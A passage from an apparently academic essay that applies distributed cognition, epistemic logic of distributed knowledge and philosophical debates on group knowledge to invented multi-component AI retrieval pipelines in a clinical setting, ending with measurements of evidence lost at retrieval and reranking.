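Work on the components within an AI system appears to be scarce. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) asserts that multi-agent systems mirror the principles of distributed cognition because knowledge and problem-solving are spread across the agents. The claim holds for the division of labor, but the comparison with navigation teams suggests that it leaves out much of what makes a crew reliable. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) instead compares teams of language models to networks of computers, each with its own memory and no view of the whole. Engineers have decades of theory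 about such networks, but much of it assumes well-defined failures such as crashes, whereas the reranker in the dose example kept running and returned five relevant passages in the correct format.

Zhou and colleagues provide the most sustained application of distributed cognition to the components of a pipeline. They argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changing what surrounds the model, by adding memory stores, reusable instructions and fixed message formats. Their reasoning resembles Hutchins's account of the speed markers. A searchable store replaces the task of recalling a fact with the easier one of recognizing it in a retrieved passage, without improving the model's recall itself. As the dose example shows, the drawback is that the model then depends on whatever selects the passages. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they describe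 retrieval errors as cases where the model reasons correctly from the wrong context.

They say they borrow an engineering insight from distributed cognition without committing to its stronger claims about what cognition is. Yet they also write that an agent's "operative intelligence" is distributed across the model, its memory, its tools and the software that monitors them. Their engineering advice does not depend on that statement, because someone who thinks that only the generator is intelligent, or that nothing in the pipeline is, would still want the correction to reach the prompt.

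## Knowledge that follows only from what the components hold together

In the interaction example, a drug warning follows from three facts. The patient's record, the product index and the safety table each hold one of these facts, but none of them contains the warning. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, defines an exact sense in which the three components together know of the danger.

### Possible worlds

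Epistemic logic describes what people know by what their information rules out. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), gives the example of someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. This person considers at least two "worlds" possible, one with sun in London and one with rain. San Francisco is sunny in both, so the person knows it is sunny there but not whether it is sunny in London.

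Let s be the actual world, and let Wᵢ(s) be the set of worlds that member i of a group considers possible there. Member i knows p, written Kᵢp, under the following condition:

Kᵢp is true at s if and only if p is true at every world in Wᵢ(s).

The actual world always belongs to Wᵢ(s), so nobody can know anything false. A group G has **distributed knowledge** of p, written D_G p, if p is true at every world that no member can rule out:

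D_G p is true at s if and only if p is true at every world in W₁(s) ∩ W₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Wₙ(s).

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) has an example with two mothers, Alice and Betty. Their daughters are each at either the playground or the library, and each girl has to call her mother if she is at the playground without the other. If neither phone rings, Alice can rule out that her daughter is alone at the playground, and Betty can rule out the same for hers. Together, these facts leave two of the four possible arrangements, with both girls at the playground or both at the library. Neither mother knows that the girls are together, but they have distributed knowledge of it. Even if they shared what they knew, they would not know which of the two places the girls were at.

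### Someone knows, everyone knows, and common knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) studies networks of computers in which each machine can act only on its own information. It describes a hierarchy of group knowledge, with distributed knowledge at the bottom. At the next level, *someone* in the group knows p, and at the level above that, *everyone* knows p, which is also called mutual knowledge. The top level is **common knowledge**, which means that everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. Each level implies the ones below it.

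The muddy children puzzle shows how the top two levels differ. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But as far as each child knows, their own forehead might be clean, in which case the other child would see no mud, so neither knows that the other knows this. Their father then announces to both that at least one of them is muddy. They knew this already, but now it is common knowledge. If he asks whether they can tell that they are muddy, both say no. Each then realizes that the other must have seen mud, and both say yes when he asks again.

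The lower levels matter more for the two invented cases. In the dose example, the fact to look for is that a 2026 correction gives the dose as 5 mg.

| Level | The correction, in the dose example | The warning, in the interaction example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Someone knows | Yes, if we count the document store | No |
| Everyone knows | No | No |
| Common knowledge | No | No |

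In the dose example, the pipeline gave the wrong answer even though one component had the correction. None of these levels specifies *which* member knows, and the component that writes the answer has to know of the danger to warn the doctor. It doesn't need common knowledge, because it can write the warning without knowing what the record tool knows.

### The interaction example in eight worlds

The interaction example depends on three yes-or-no facts, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. We assume the patient takes nothing else that could react with the new drug, so the warning is true only in world 1, the actual world.

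| World | Patient takes brand A | Brand A contains X | Table forbids X with the new drug | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Table |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Index |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Index, table |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Record |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Record, table |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Record, index |
| 8 | No | No | No | Record, index, table |

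The record leaves worlds 1 to 4 open, the index leaves 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the table leaves 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each set includes world 1, where the warning is true, and three worlds where it is false, so no component knows that the patient is in danger. Only world 1 is in all three sets, so the components have distributed knowledge of the danger.

Each component has only one of the facts, so any two together still leave two worlds possible. The record and the table, for instance, leave worlds 1 and 3, and the warning is false in world 3. The muddy children puzzle with three children has the same structure of eight worlds, but each child can see two of the three foreheads, so any two children could work out which world is actual by telling each other what they see.

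### What the definition assumes

Under this definition, every member knows every logical consequence of its information. If someone knows p and knows that p implies q, then q is true in every world they consider possible, so they count as knowing q. *A Model for Knowledge* calls such reasoners logically omniscient, and concedes that a child who was not particularly bright might have enough information to work out that they were muddy but fail to do so. By the same definition, a generator with all three facts in its prompt "knows" the warning even if it writes that the new drug is safe.

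The assumption looks even stranger in mathematics. In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer imagine three computer scientists trying to prove that P ≠ NP. Two have each proved a lemma, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the conjecture. They could finish the proof by meeting. But a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so under a literal reading of the definition, each scientist already knew the result before they met. The interaction example avoids this problem because each of its facts could have been false.

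The definition doesn't require anyone to combine the facts, either. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) calls distributed knowledge hypothetical, because it is enough that the members *could* learn something by combining what they know. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of *Reasoning about Knowledge*, describes it as what a "wise man" would know if he knew everything each member knows. The book ascribes knowledge to the parts of a system from outside, as its designer might, and doesn't require the parts to compute what they know or answer questions about it. According to the book, it is useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires.

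*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) suggests thinking of distributed knowledge as what a third party outside the system would know if they had access to every member's information. It points out that informal descriptions often misrepresent the concept by suggesting that the members talk to each other. An engineer reading a complete trace is roughly in the third party's position. So is someone who looks at a ship's log and chart just before the plotter draws the lines. By this definition, the navigation team already has distributed knowledge of the ship's position at that point.

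An outsider can know things that a member could never learn. In world 1, it is true that "the drug is dangerous for the patient and the generator does not know it". The components have distributed knowledge of this statement, and the engineer could know it too, but telling the generator would make it false. Galimullin and Kuijer therefore treat distributed knowledge as knowledge of what was true before the members shared anything.

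Finally, the definition treats stored data as knowledge, which is reasonable only if the data are reliable. We used the index to rule out worlds 3, 4, 7 and 8, assuming its entry could not be wrong. *A Model for Knowledge* requires us to build any relevant doubt into the worlds themselves. Suppose the manufacturer may have changed the formula of brand A since the index was last updated. Each world must then also specify whether the entry is current. If it is, brand A contains X, and if it isn't, brand A may or may not contain X. Combining everything the components hold now leaves three worlds. The patient is safe in one of them, so the components no longer have distributed knowledge of the warning.

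False data cause a worse problem. In the dose example, the old guideline rules out every world in which the recommended dose is 5 mg, and the correction rules out every world in which it is anything else. If we count both documents as knowledge, no worlds remain, so any statement is trivially true in every remaining world. The pipeline would "know" that the dose is 5 mg and also that it is 500 mg. Someone has to decide which document is right before the definition is useful.

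### When members cannot say what they know

Van der Hoek and colleagues show that a group can have distributed knowledge that its members would never learn from each other, however long they talked. They define a principle of *full communication*, which holds if everything that a group knows in the distributed sense follows logically from statements that individual members know. The standard definition of distributed knowledge does not guarantee that this principle holds.

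*Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited* (Roelofsen, 2005) gives a counterexample with four worlds, which we can restate in terms of two components. Each stores a symbol, 0 or 1, and a patient is allergic to a drug exactly when the two symbols differ. The first component has 0 and the second has 1. Neither symbol alone shows whether the patient is allergic, but together they leave only one possible world, in which the patient is allergic.

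Now suppose the components can make statements about the allergy and about what each of them knows, but cannot refer to the symbols. The first component can report that it does not know whether the patient is allergic, but it could have reported the same if its symbol had been 1. Everything else it knows and can express would be equally uninformative. The same is true of the second component, so they could exchange any number of these statements without learning whether the patient is allergic.

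Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that full communication holds if there are finitely many worlds and, for any two of them, some statement in the language is true in one and false in the other. Neither condition is enough alone. The eight worlds of the interaction example meet both, because any two differ on at least one of the three facts and the components can state each fact in a sentence, so the components can arrive at the warning by communicating.

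Components might also share information without sentences. Galimullin and Kuijer mention merging databases or neural networks, which would let the two components in the allergy case combine their symbols directly. But in most pipelines, the message format limits what one component can pass to another. If the record tool could return only "conflict" or "no conflict found", it would probably return "no conflict found" for both a patient on brand A and a patient who takes nothing, and no later component could distinguish the two patients.

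### The messages that would have to pass

Halpern and Moses use the term *fact discovery* for communication that turns distributed knowledge into knowledge that some member has. Their example is deadlock, in which computers stop because each is waiting for another. The network has distributed knowledge of the deadlock from the start, but a detection algorithm has to run before any one machine knows about it.

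A pipeline could discover the warning in several ways. The simplest is to send all three facts to the generator and rely on it to draw the conclusion. Alternatively, the conclusion could develop along a chain:

1. The record component tells the index component that the patient takes brand A.
2. The index component tells the table component that the patient takes compound X.
3. The table component tells the generator that the patient must not take the new drug.

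In the chain, the second and third components can each output something new because of the message they received. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023), which defines distributed knowledge in terms of a rational dialogue, likewise finds that the inferences members make while communicating are crucial to what they can learn. The generator no longer has to work out the interaction, but the index and table components have to do more than look things up.

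The order of the components matters in a one-way pipeline, which normally sends each output only to the next component. In the variants that Galimullin and Kuijer study, every member hears every statement, so the order makes no difference to what they can learn if each member makes only one statement. In a pipeline that ran from the table to the record and then to the index, the record component would have to pass on the prohibition on X along with the name of brand A, although nothing in the patient's record suggests that X is relevant. If it forwarded only its own result, the warning would be lost.

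Running all three searches at once would not work either. The doctor's question names the patient and the new drug, which is enough to search the record and the table, but it mentions neither brand A nor compound X. The index search therefore has to follow either the record search, to find out what brand A contains, or the table search, to find out which brands contain X. Even if every component is accurate, the pipeline cannot produce the warning unless one of those results reaches the index or the index returns its entire contents.

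An orchestrator that consults only the record and the table is left with worlds 1 and 3, so it knows that there is a conflict if brand A contains X. According to the logic, it also knows that it does not know whether brand A contains X. It should therefore query the index, and reporting "no conflict" would be an error. A language model may not notice that it lacks this information, so one option is to have another component do the reasoning. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proposes a design in which a language model interprets messages and suggests actions while a separate logical component maintains the authoritative record of the system's state. This component could draw consequences that the model misses, but presumably only from facts that the model had translated correctly.

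A memory that every component can read seems a more general solution. Halpern and Moses note that if all the members' knowledge is based on the contents of a shared memory, the hierarchy collapses and distributed knowledge is the same as common knowledge. This again assumes that members draw every consequence of what the memory contains, but a language model's prompt may have room for only part of the memory.

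The three components have the same distributed knowledge in all of these designs, including those that never warn the doctor. Distributed knowledge is therefore what a pipeline could come to know if its components exchanged the right messages and drew the right conclusions. To say that the pipeline *does* know of the danger, we would need more, such as a component that has worked out the warning and can use it in the answer. Some philosophers argue that a group can know something that no member knows, but they need a stronger argument than the fact that the warning follows from what the components hold.

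## Whether a system can know what none of its components represents

Distributed knowledge, in the logicians' sense, is not enough to show that the pipeline in the interaction example *knows* of the danger. For that, a philosopher would need an argument about what the pipeline does. Let p be a true statement, for instance that the new drug is dangerous for this patient. The argument has three premises:

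1. What the system does depends reliably on whether p is true.
2. No component of the system represents p.
3. Reliable dependence of this kind, when it guides the system's conduct, is enough for knowledge.

It follows that the system knows p although none of its components represents p.

The interaction example as it stands fails even the first premise. An orchestrator that skips the product index reports no conflict whether or not brand A contains compound X, so its answer does not depend on whether the patient is in danger. The argument needs a system that responds to the danger without stating it, and a small change to the example provides one. Suppose a prescription program sends a fixed question to each of three components: whether the patient takes brand A, whether brand A contains X, and whether X is unsafe with the new drug. If all three reply "yes", the program holds the order; otherwise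 it releases it. The program contains no text about drugs, only a rule for combining three replies. As long as the components are accurate, it holds the order exactly when the danger exists. We can call this the **hold variant**.

### Whether any component represents it

A component that writes p in an answer represents p. If a generator produces the sentence "this patient must not take the new drug", the sentence is in the trace and later components can use it. This rules out many apparent examples of a system knowing something that none of its components represents. Philosophers usually ask whether a group can know something that none of its *people* knows, and they do not count computers or documents as members.

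Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, defend the view that a group can know what none of its components represents. They discuss a case that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey adapted from Deborah Tollefsen. The 47 members of a United Nations commission separately enter data into a computer, which works out that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising and sends this result to the *New York Times*. No member is aware of the result, but the computer has put it into words. The computer would be a component in a pipeline, so the case shows content that no person in the group endorses rather than content that no component represents.

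Shieber's *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* gives a much older example, in which de Prony organized almost 100 workers to calculate 18 volumes of mathematical tables. One group chose the formulas, seven or eight people turned these into numbers, and 60 to 80 others did the rest by adding and subtracting. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they were usually more accurate than those who did. Shieber concludes that expertise can belong to a network and not to the people in it. That seems right, but a worker still wrote down each number in the tables.

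Hiller and Randall also invent a case that comes closer. In their Pi Society, 1,000 people each memorize a different 1,000 digits of pi, and a sheet of paper lists their names in order. Together they have the first million digits, which nobody could memorize alone. To find digit 345,678, someone would look up the 346th name and ask that person for their 678th digit. Each digit is represented by one member, so the only thing no component represents is the whole sequence.

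In the hold variant, the content only shapes an action. Whether the program represents the danger depends on what representation requires. If it requires something like a sentence, nothing in the system represents the danger. On a more liberal theory, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, provided the system uses the state because of that correlation. On that theory, the program's decision to hold the order represents the danger.

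This makes the argument awkward to defend, because its supporters need a strict standard for a component to represent p but a relaxed one for the whole system to know p. They could reply that the hold depends on the danger only because of what the other three components do, so the credit belongs to the whole system. But a fuel gauge's needle also depends on a float in the tank, and we still say that the needle represents the fuel level. The second premise is therefore hard to satisfy without a strict view of representation. A weaker version of the argument, that the system knows something no component knows or endorses, avoids this difficulty but still assumes that reliable dependence is enough for knowledge.

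### Giere's cognition without a knower

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted that cognition can extend across people and instruments, but denied that knowledge can. His main example was the Hubble Space Telescope, whose images depend on detectors, computers, relay satellites and a large staff. According to Vaesen in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Giere called this whole arrangement a distributed cognitive system because nobody could produce the images without the equipment, and because the idea promised to give historians, philosophers and sociologists of science a common framework.

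Giere nevertheless reserved belief and knowledge for the people in the system. A person with a desktop computer can multiply ten-digit numbers much faster than the person could alone, so Giere thought it reasonable to call the pair a cognitive system. But he thought it would defy common sense to say that the pair "forgets" the answer or "regrets forgetting" it. He also thought scientific knowledge requires understanding how reliably the equipment produces its results, and only the scientists understand this.

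The appeal to common sense is the weaker reason. A system can know something without being capable of regret, and people readily say that a computer remembers a password. In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), Giere asks how best to develop a theory that suits the study of science and technology, rather than treating the matter as a simple question of fact.

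Even so, his distinction between cognition and knowledge is coherent. In *Friends with benefits!*, Magnus and McClamrock (2014) count an activity as distributed cognition if we would call the task cognitive when one person did it alone, and if the process extends beyond that person. Adding up a bill with a cash register qualifies, and presumably so does a doctor using a pipeline to look up a dose. The test concerns only the task and the process, and they take no position on whether a scientific team has a "hive mind". Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, similarly argues that when we credit a group with solving a problem, we imply only that several agents brought about the outcome, not that there is a further agent above them.

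Vaesen objects that Giere cannot consistently stop there. Suppose the Hubble system's function is to produce knowledge. We can divide this into four steps:

capture data → transmit it to Earth → put it in a form people can use → turn it into knowledge.

If only people can know things, a scientist performs the last step alone. Vaesen argues that this step is then the same as the function of the whole system, whereas a part should do something different from the whole. No part of a watch, for example, keeps time by itself. Describing the telescope and the scientist as two systems, one producing data and the other producing knowledge, would be simpler but would return to the traditional picture of individual cognition, which Giere wanted to replace.

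The claim that the last step is the same as the whole function is doubtful. The scientist starts with images, while the whole system starts with light from distant galaxies. On a ship, the plotter turns bearings into a position, but plotting is not the navigation team's entire task. Vaesen's second argument, however, does not depend on this claim. If the two-system description explains everything that Giere's does, we should keep it, as the more conservative of the two, until someone shows what Giere's adds. This is a reasonable challenge to Giere, though it only gives us a reason to wait for better evidence and does not prove him wrong.

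In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* (2011), Giere replied to Vaesen, who had relied on a "parity principle" that treats people and artifacts as equivalent in a cognitive system because both transform and pass on representations. Giere says that Vaesen misinterprets the principle, and that he himself rejects it anyway. He thinks scientific cognition extends beyond people but is still centered on them. Matthew Brown, another philosopher of science, describes Giere's view in *Science as socially distributed cognition* as the more cautious of two ways to understand the whole project. According to Magnus and McClamrock, Brown also doubts that a cognitive system must have a specific task, since he is presumably a cognitive system himself and was not built for any one task.

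Giere recommended impersonal language, such as "This experiment has shown that…", for results that no single scientist can claim. For a pipeline, the equivalent would be "this run shows that the drug is dangerous". Uygun Tunç (2023) objects in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* that it is then possible that nobody learns anything from the most successful research. Uygun Tunç proposes separating the *production* of knowledge from its *possession*. A collaboration can produce knowledge, and individual scientists can then come to possess it if they meet certain conditions.

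Giere's view fits a pipeline well when the pipeline gives a correct warning to a doctor who has good grounds to trust it. It fits the hold variant less well, because the program may protect the patient before anyone learns why, and on Giere's view nobody then knows of the danger. Vaesen points out that, on Giere's assumptions, even if the instruments wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, there would be no knowledge until a human scientist approved it.

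### Bird's social knowing and Lackey's objections

Alexander Bird takes the opposite view. Bird, in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, draws on distributed cognition and on the sociology of Émile Durkheim to explain when a collection of people forms a group that can know things. His account is functional, meaning that it looks for structures that do for a group what knowledge does for a person. As Hiller and Randall report it, such a group must satisfy three conditions:

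- It characteristically produces propositions, which can be true or false.
- It has mechanisms whose function is to make those propositions more likely to be true.
- It uses them as inputs to its actions or its further thinking.

The scientific community meets these conditions by publishing papers, reviewing them, and basing policy and later research on them. Bird also emphasizes that the information must be accessible to the members who need it. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* describes two of Bird's cases. Dr. Q makes a discovery but dies without publishing it, so science never knew it. Dr. N publishes a discovery in a reputable journal and dies, and everyone forgets it. Bird says that science still knows what Dr. N found, because scientists can look it up.

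Bird's account supports the conclusion that a group can know what none of its people knows. It gives less support to the claim that a system can know what no *component* represents, since the journal contains Dr. N's finding. Bird also imagines a research team, which Uygun Tunç discusses, in which a mathematician proves that if p then q, a physicist establishes p, and an assistant publishes q by prior arrangement. The two researchers never communicate. Bird says that only the team knows q, but here too a component, the publication, contains it. Uygun Tunç also doubts that this is a team, because nothing in the case would change if both researchers were dead.

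Lackey's objections concern the connection between knowledge and action. She assumes that someone who knows p can rationally act as if p is true, and that a group can act only if one of its members does something that contributes to the action. After everyone has forgotten Dr. N's discovery, any scientist who acts as if it were true does so by luck. The scientific community could then also act as if it were true only by luck, so it does not know what Dr. N discovered.

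Povich replies that Lackey has not distinguished between acting *on* knowledge and merely acting in line with it. The scientists who get lucky never use the publication, so their conduct is no evidence of what science could do with it. He imagines one automated system that screens old results for quality and another that uses them to suggest new drugs. If these systems found Dr. N's paper and a scientist clicked "approve" on the resulting suggestion, the community would be acting on the discovery even though no individual was aware of it.

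In the United Nations case, Lackey compares the computer's automatic message to an elevator door opening, which is not an action. She adds that if the commission voted on whether to fund programs for Latinos, its members would vote no, because none of them knows about the rising birth rate. Hiller and Randall respond that a vote is the wrong way for this group to use what it knows. The members could agree in advance to fund the programs if the computer finds that the birth rate is rising. The commission would then act appropriately on a result nobody had read.

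The hold variant works this way, and it shows why Lackey's objection has some force. Suppose the program holds the order, and a doctor then asks the pipeline's generator whether the new drug is safe with brand A. If the generator has no access to the product index, it may answer yes. The system would then be preventing the prescription and recommending it at the same time. A person who did this would seem confused, and we would hesitate to say that they knew of the danger. Hiller and Randall can reply that groups have narrower purposes than people, so we should not expect their knowledge to guide everything they do. The two sides disagree partly about how many different uses information must have before it counts as known, and neither gives a precise threshold.

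Lackey also describes a case much like the interaction example. One police officer knows that seven-year-old Jimmy is missing. A second knows that Jimmy was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt that morning, and a third has seen a child in such a shirt walking with a man in a park. None of them talks to the others. Lackey presumes that, on Bird's view, the police department knows that the child in the park is probably Jimmy because its members can access the facts. She finds this implausible.

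Hiller and Randall agree with her that the department does not know, and conclude that access is not enough. They argue that a group knows p only if its structure is designed to obtain that kind of information and is working properly. They imagine a central computer that collects the officers' reports, combines them, and prints an alert. In that version, they say, the department knows where the missing child probably is before any officer reads the alert. If the computer has broken down, the department doesn't know, although every officer's thoughts are the same in both cases.

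This improves on access alone because it explains why combining the facts matters. But the printed alert states the conclusion, so a component does represent it. Hiller and Randall also cite Hutchins's navigation team, saying that no crew member knows where the ship is, but in Hutchins's own account the plotter can see the position once the lines cross on the chart. *Nonreductive group knowledge revisited* defends a position between Bird's and Lackey's, on which some group knowledge goes beyond what the members know but all of it is anchored in facts about individuals. The broken computer is a problem for this position only if we accept Hiller and Randall's judgment that the department's knowledge changes when the computer breaks.

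Lackey also objects that Dr. N's paper is like an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. The recipient is *in a position to know* of the crime but does not know of it yet. Povich compares the paper to a memory that someone has not recalled recently. The correction in the dose example is more like the letter, because neither the generator nor the verifier can retrieve it once the reranker has dropped it.

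Lackey's other objection is that if most scientists came to believe the opposite of what Dr. N found, their shared belief would count against the discovery and prevent the community from knowing it. Povich replies that the paper might count against the mistaken belief instead, or that the two might cancel out. The pipeline in the dose example has both documents and confidently gives the old dose. Even if the two cancel out, as Povich suggests, it would be hard to maintain that the pipeline knows the new dose.

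### Who gets the credit

The third premise is difficult partly because reliability can be accidental. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, a brain lesion reliably causes someone to form a true belief, and most philosophers would not call this knowledge. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, explains such cases by requiring that a true belief be significantly due to the knower's own cognitive skill, though that skill may still depend heavily on other people or on technology.

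This lets Pritchard distinguish several kinds of social knowledge. In the simplest, a scientist relies on a trusted colleague to report the calibration of an instrument, but uses their own judgment about whether to believe the report. If the two work together for long enough, with constant feedback between them, the colleague's thinking may become part of the scientist's own cognitive process. Pritchard calls the result *socially extended* knowledge, but it still belongs to an individual. Irreducible group knowledge would require a group agent with beliefs of its own, distinct from the agents who make it up. (Pritchard calls this "distributed knowledge", but he does not mean what the logicians mean by the term.)

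Pritchard argues that people often cite teamwork as evidence for group knowledge when it is equally good evidence for individual knowledge with a lot of help. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina studied particle physics experiments so large that no participant knew everything about them, and concluded that the experiment itself was a new kind of knower. Pritchard thinks anyone who says this must first show that the weaker descriptions are inadequate. He also cites K. Brad Wray's observation that when a researcher fabricates data, colleagues hold that person responsible and not the whole team. This suggests that the responsibility belonged to individuals all along.

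When a doctor checks a pipeline's answer against a patient's circumstances, we can usually just say that the doctor knows the right dose with the help of technology, much as an astronomer knows things with the help of the Hubble telescope. If the doctor had used the pipeline so long that consulting it was as fluent as remembering, Pritchard's account might treat it as part of the doctor's own thinking. Neither description fits the hold variant before someone learns of the danger, because there is no individual to credit with the success. We would have to accept either that the pipeline is an agent with beliefs or that nobody yet knows. The program's one-line rule gives us little reason to think the pipeline is such an agent.

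### Three checkers who all disagree with the answer

A voting case raises a different problem, because the system outputs p although its components reject it. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three checkers vote on the facts behind the drug warning, and each rejects a different one.

| | Patient takes brand A | Brand A contains X | X is unsafe with the new drug | All three are true |
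|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three facts passes by two votes to one, but every checker rejects the conclusion that all three are true. A system that follows the majority on every question would contradict itself. If the system instead votes only on the separate facts and derives the conclusion from them, it will warn the doctor of a danger that all of its checkers reject. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group with consistent views cannot simply copy the majority view of its members on each question. They regard some groups that keep their views consistent in other ways as agents in their own right.

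The method is often a good one. Suppose each checker is right about each fact with probability 0.9, all of their errors are independent, and each fact is as likely to be true as false before they vote. The majority is then right about a given fact with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

and right about all three with probability 0.972³, or about 0.92. One checker working alone would be right about all three with probability of only 0.9³, or about 0.73. When the system warns the doctor, therefore, the warning is true about 92% of the time.

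But here the checkers split two to one on every fact. Because they are equally reliable, the vote against a fact cancels one of the two in favor. That leaves each fact with a probability of 0.9, and the warning with 0.9³, or about 0.73. If all three checkers had accepted all three facts, the system would have written the same sentence, but the warning's probability would have been over 0.99.

Even if the warning is true, it is doubtful that the system knows it. The method is fairly reliable overall, but it is wrong more than a quarter of the time when the votes fall this way. Choosing between these measures is what epistemologists call the *generality problem*, because we have to decide how broadly to describe a method before we can say how reliable it is. A 73% chance of a dangerous interaction is a good reason to hold the prescription, but one can be right to act on a risk without knowing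 that the danger is real. Although no checker endorses the warning, the component that writes it does represent it, so this is not a case of a statement that no component represents.

A group can also fail to know something that its members know. LSE's *Who Knows?* describes a jury whose members all have reliable evidence that the defendant is guilty, but the jury does not know this when it follows the standards that govern juries. A pipeline could likewise fail to know the right dose if one component had learned it in training but the system's rules restricted that component to the retrieved passages.

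### Adding up what employees know

American courts have faced a practical version of this question. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, each for less than that amount. The law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank had not reported these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability by doing so.

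The offense also had to be willful, which the jury could not establish just by adding up what employees knew. It had to find that an employee had acted willfully or that the bank had shown flagrant indifference to its duties. Later courts were more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, a federal appeals court considered the state of mind of the official who made or issued a statement, not the collective knowledge of everyone at the company. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court overturned a finding that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims to the government, because the instructions had allowed the jury to infer guilty knowledge by combining innocent facts known to employees who might never have been in contact.

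Like the logicians' definition, the collective-knowledge doctrine does not require anyone to have put the facts together. But a court decides whom to hold liable, and it can treat a bank as knowing something because the bank ought to have passed the information along. This sensibly discourages companies from keeping their employees ignorant, without requiring that the bank have a mind. Lackey, whom Uygun Tunç quotes, warns that treating pieces of knowledge as group knowledge without any communication invites philosophical, legal and moral abuses. Judges in the later decisions share some of her concern, particularly where the law punishes deception.

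### The verdicts on the two examples

These writers wrote mostly about groups of people, so their views must be extended to pipelines. The table gives the most natural extension of each view. It includes the hold variant because the positions differ more on it.

| Position | Dose example: does the pipeline know the new dose? | Interaction example: does it know of the danger? | Hold variant: does it know of the danger? |
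|---|---|---|---|
| Giere | No. Only the doctor could know it, and the doctor has read "10 mg" | No | No, until a person learns of it |
| Vaesen | No, if knowledge requires human endorsement | No | No, on the same condition |
| Bird | No, because the generator cannot reach the correction. Possibly yes if it could search again | No, if the information must be able to play a role in decisions. Yes, if access to the separate facts is enough | Doubtful, because "hold" is not a proposition |
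| Hiller and Randall | No, because the structure for finding current doses did not work properly | No, because nothing combined the facts | Probably yes |
| Lackey | No. At most, it was in a position to know | No | No, because no member believes it |
| Pritchard | No | No | No, unless the pipeline is an agent with beliefs |
| *Bank of New England* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On most of these positions, the pipeline did not know the new dose, although we would say that a person who had read the same 50 passages did. Unlike any of the components, that person could compare the old guideline with the correction. We can still say that the pipeline *should* have had the right dose. Hiller and Randall make a similar point about the missing child. The police department did not know where he was, but an auditor could examine how it handled the officers' reports and recommend changes. The auditor would need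 to find out where the information stopped, which does not require deciding whether a police department can know anything.

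## Information lost between one component and the final answer

In the dose example, the reranker drops the correction, but the pipeline could have lost it at several other points between the document store and the answer. To repair such a pipeline, an engineer has to know how much information is lost at each point and whether a later step could recover it.

### From the search to the verifier

A retriever drops every passage below its cut-off, however small the difference in score. The correction in the dose example ranked 12th, so a pipeline that retrieved ten passages would have lost it before reranking. *LUCid* (2026), which concerns assistants that search a user's earlier sessions, points out that a reranker chooses only from what the retriever returned. The reranker's recall, the share of relevant items it returns, therefore cannot exceed the retriever's.

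Chen, Hou and Rui (2026), in *When Rerankers Work Together*, measured this kind of loss with NoLiMa, a test that surrounds a short piece of evidence with about 32,000 tokens from a book. The question and the evidence have no distinctive words in common, so a search has to match them by meaning. Each method could keep at most 30% of the text. A small embedding model that ranked sentences by similarity to the question kept the evidence in 72.2% of 870 cases and lost it in the rest. Searches are usually easier than this. In the NICE guideline system, for example, the right passage was seldom missing from the top five results, even before reranking.

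Reranking can remove evidence that an earlier stage ranked highly. Chen and colleagues trained a small scoring model that, on its own, kept the evidence in 86.1% of cases. When they passed its best candidates to a standard reranker and applied the same 30% limit to the result, the evidence survived in only 72.5% of cases. The reranker alone kept it in 50.7%. The combination therefore kept the evidence much more often than the reranker alone, but less often than the scoring model alone.

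Many pipelines also shorten what they retrieve. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of language models in which a *compressor* summarizes a long text and a *predictor* answers a question from the summary alone. This two-part scheme isolates the effect of a summary well, though Liu and colleagues consider it somewhat arbitrary as a general framework for designing agents. One set of tests used the records of 20 invented patients. The compressor received the question and instructions to include everything needed to answer it.

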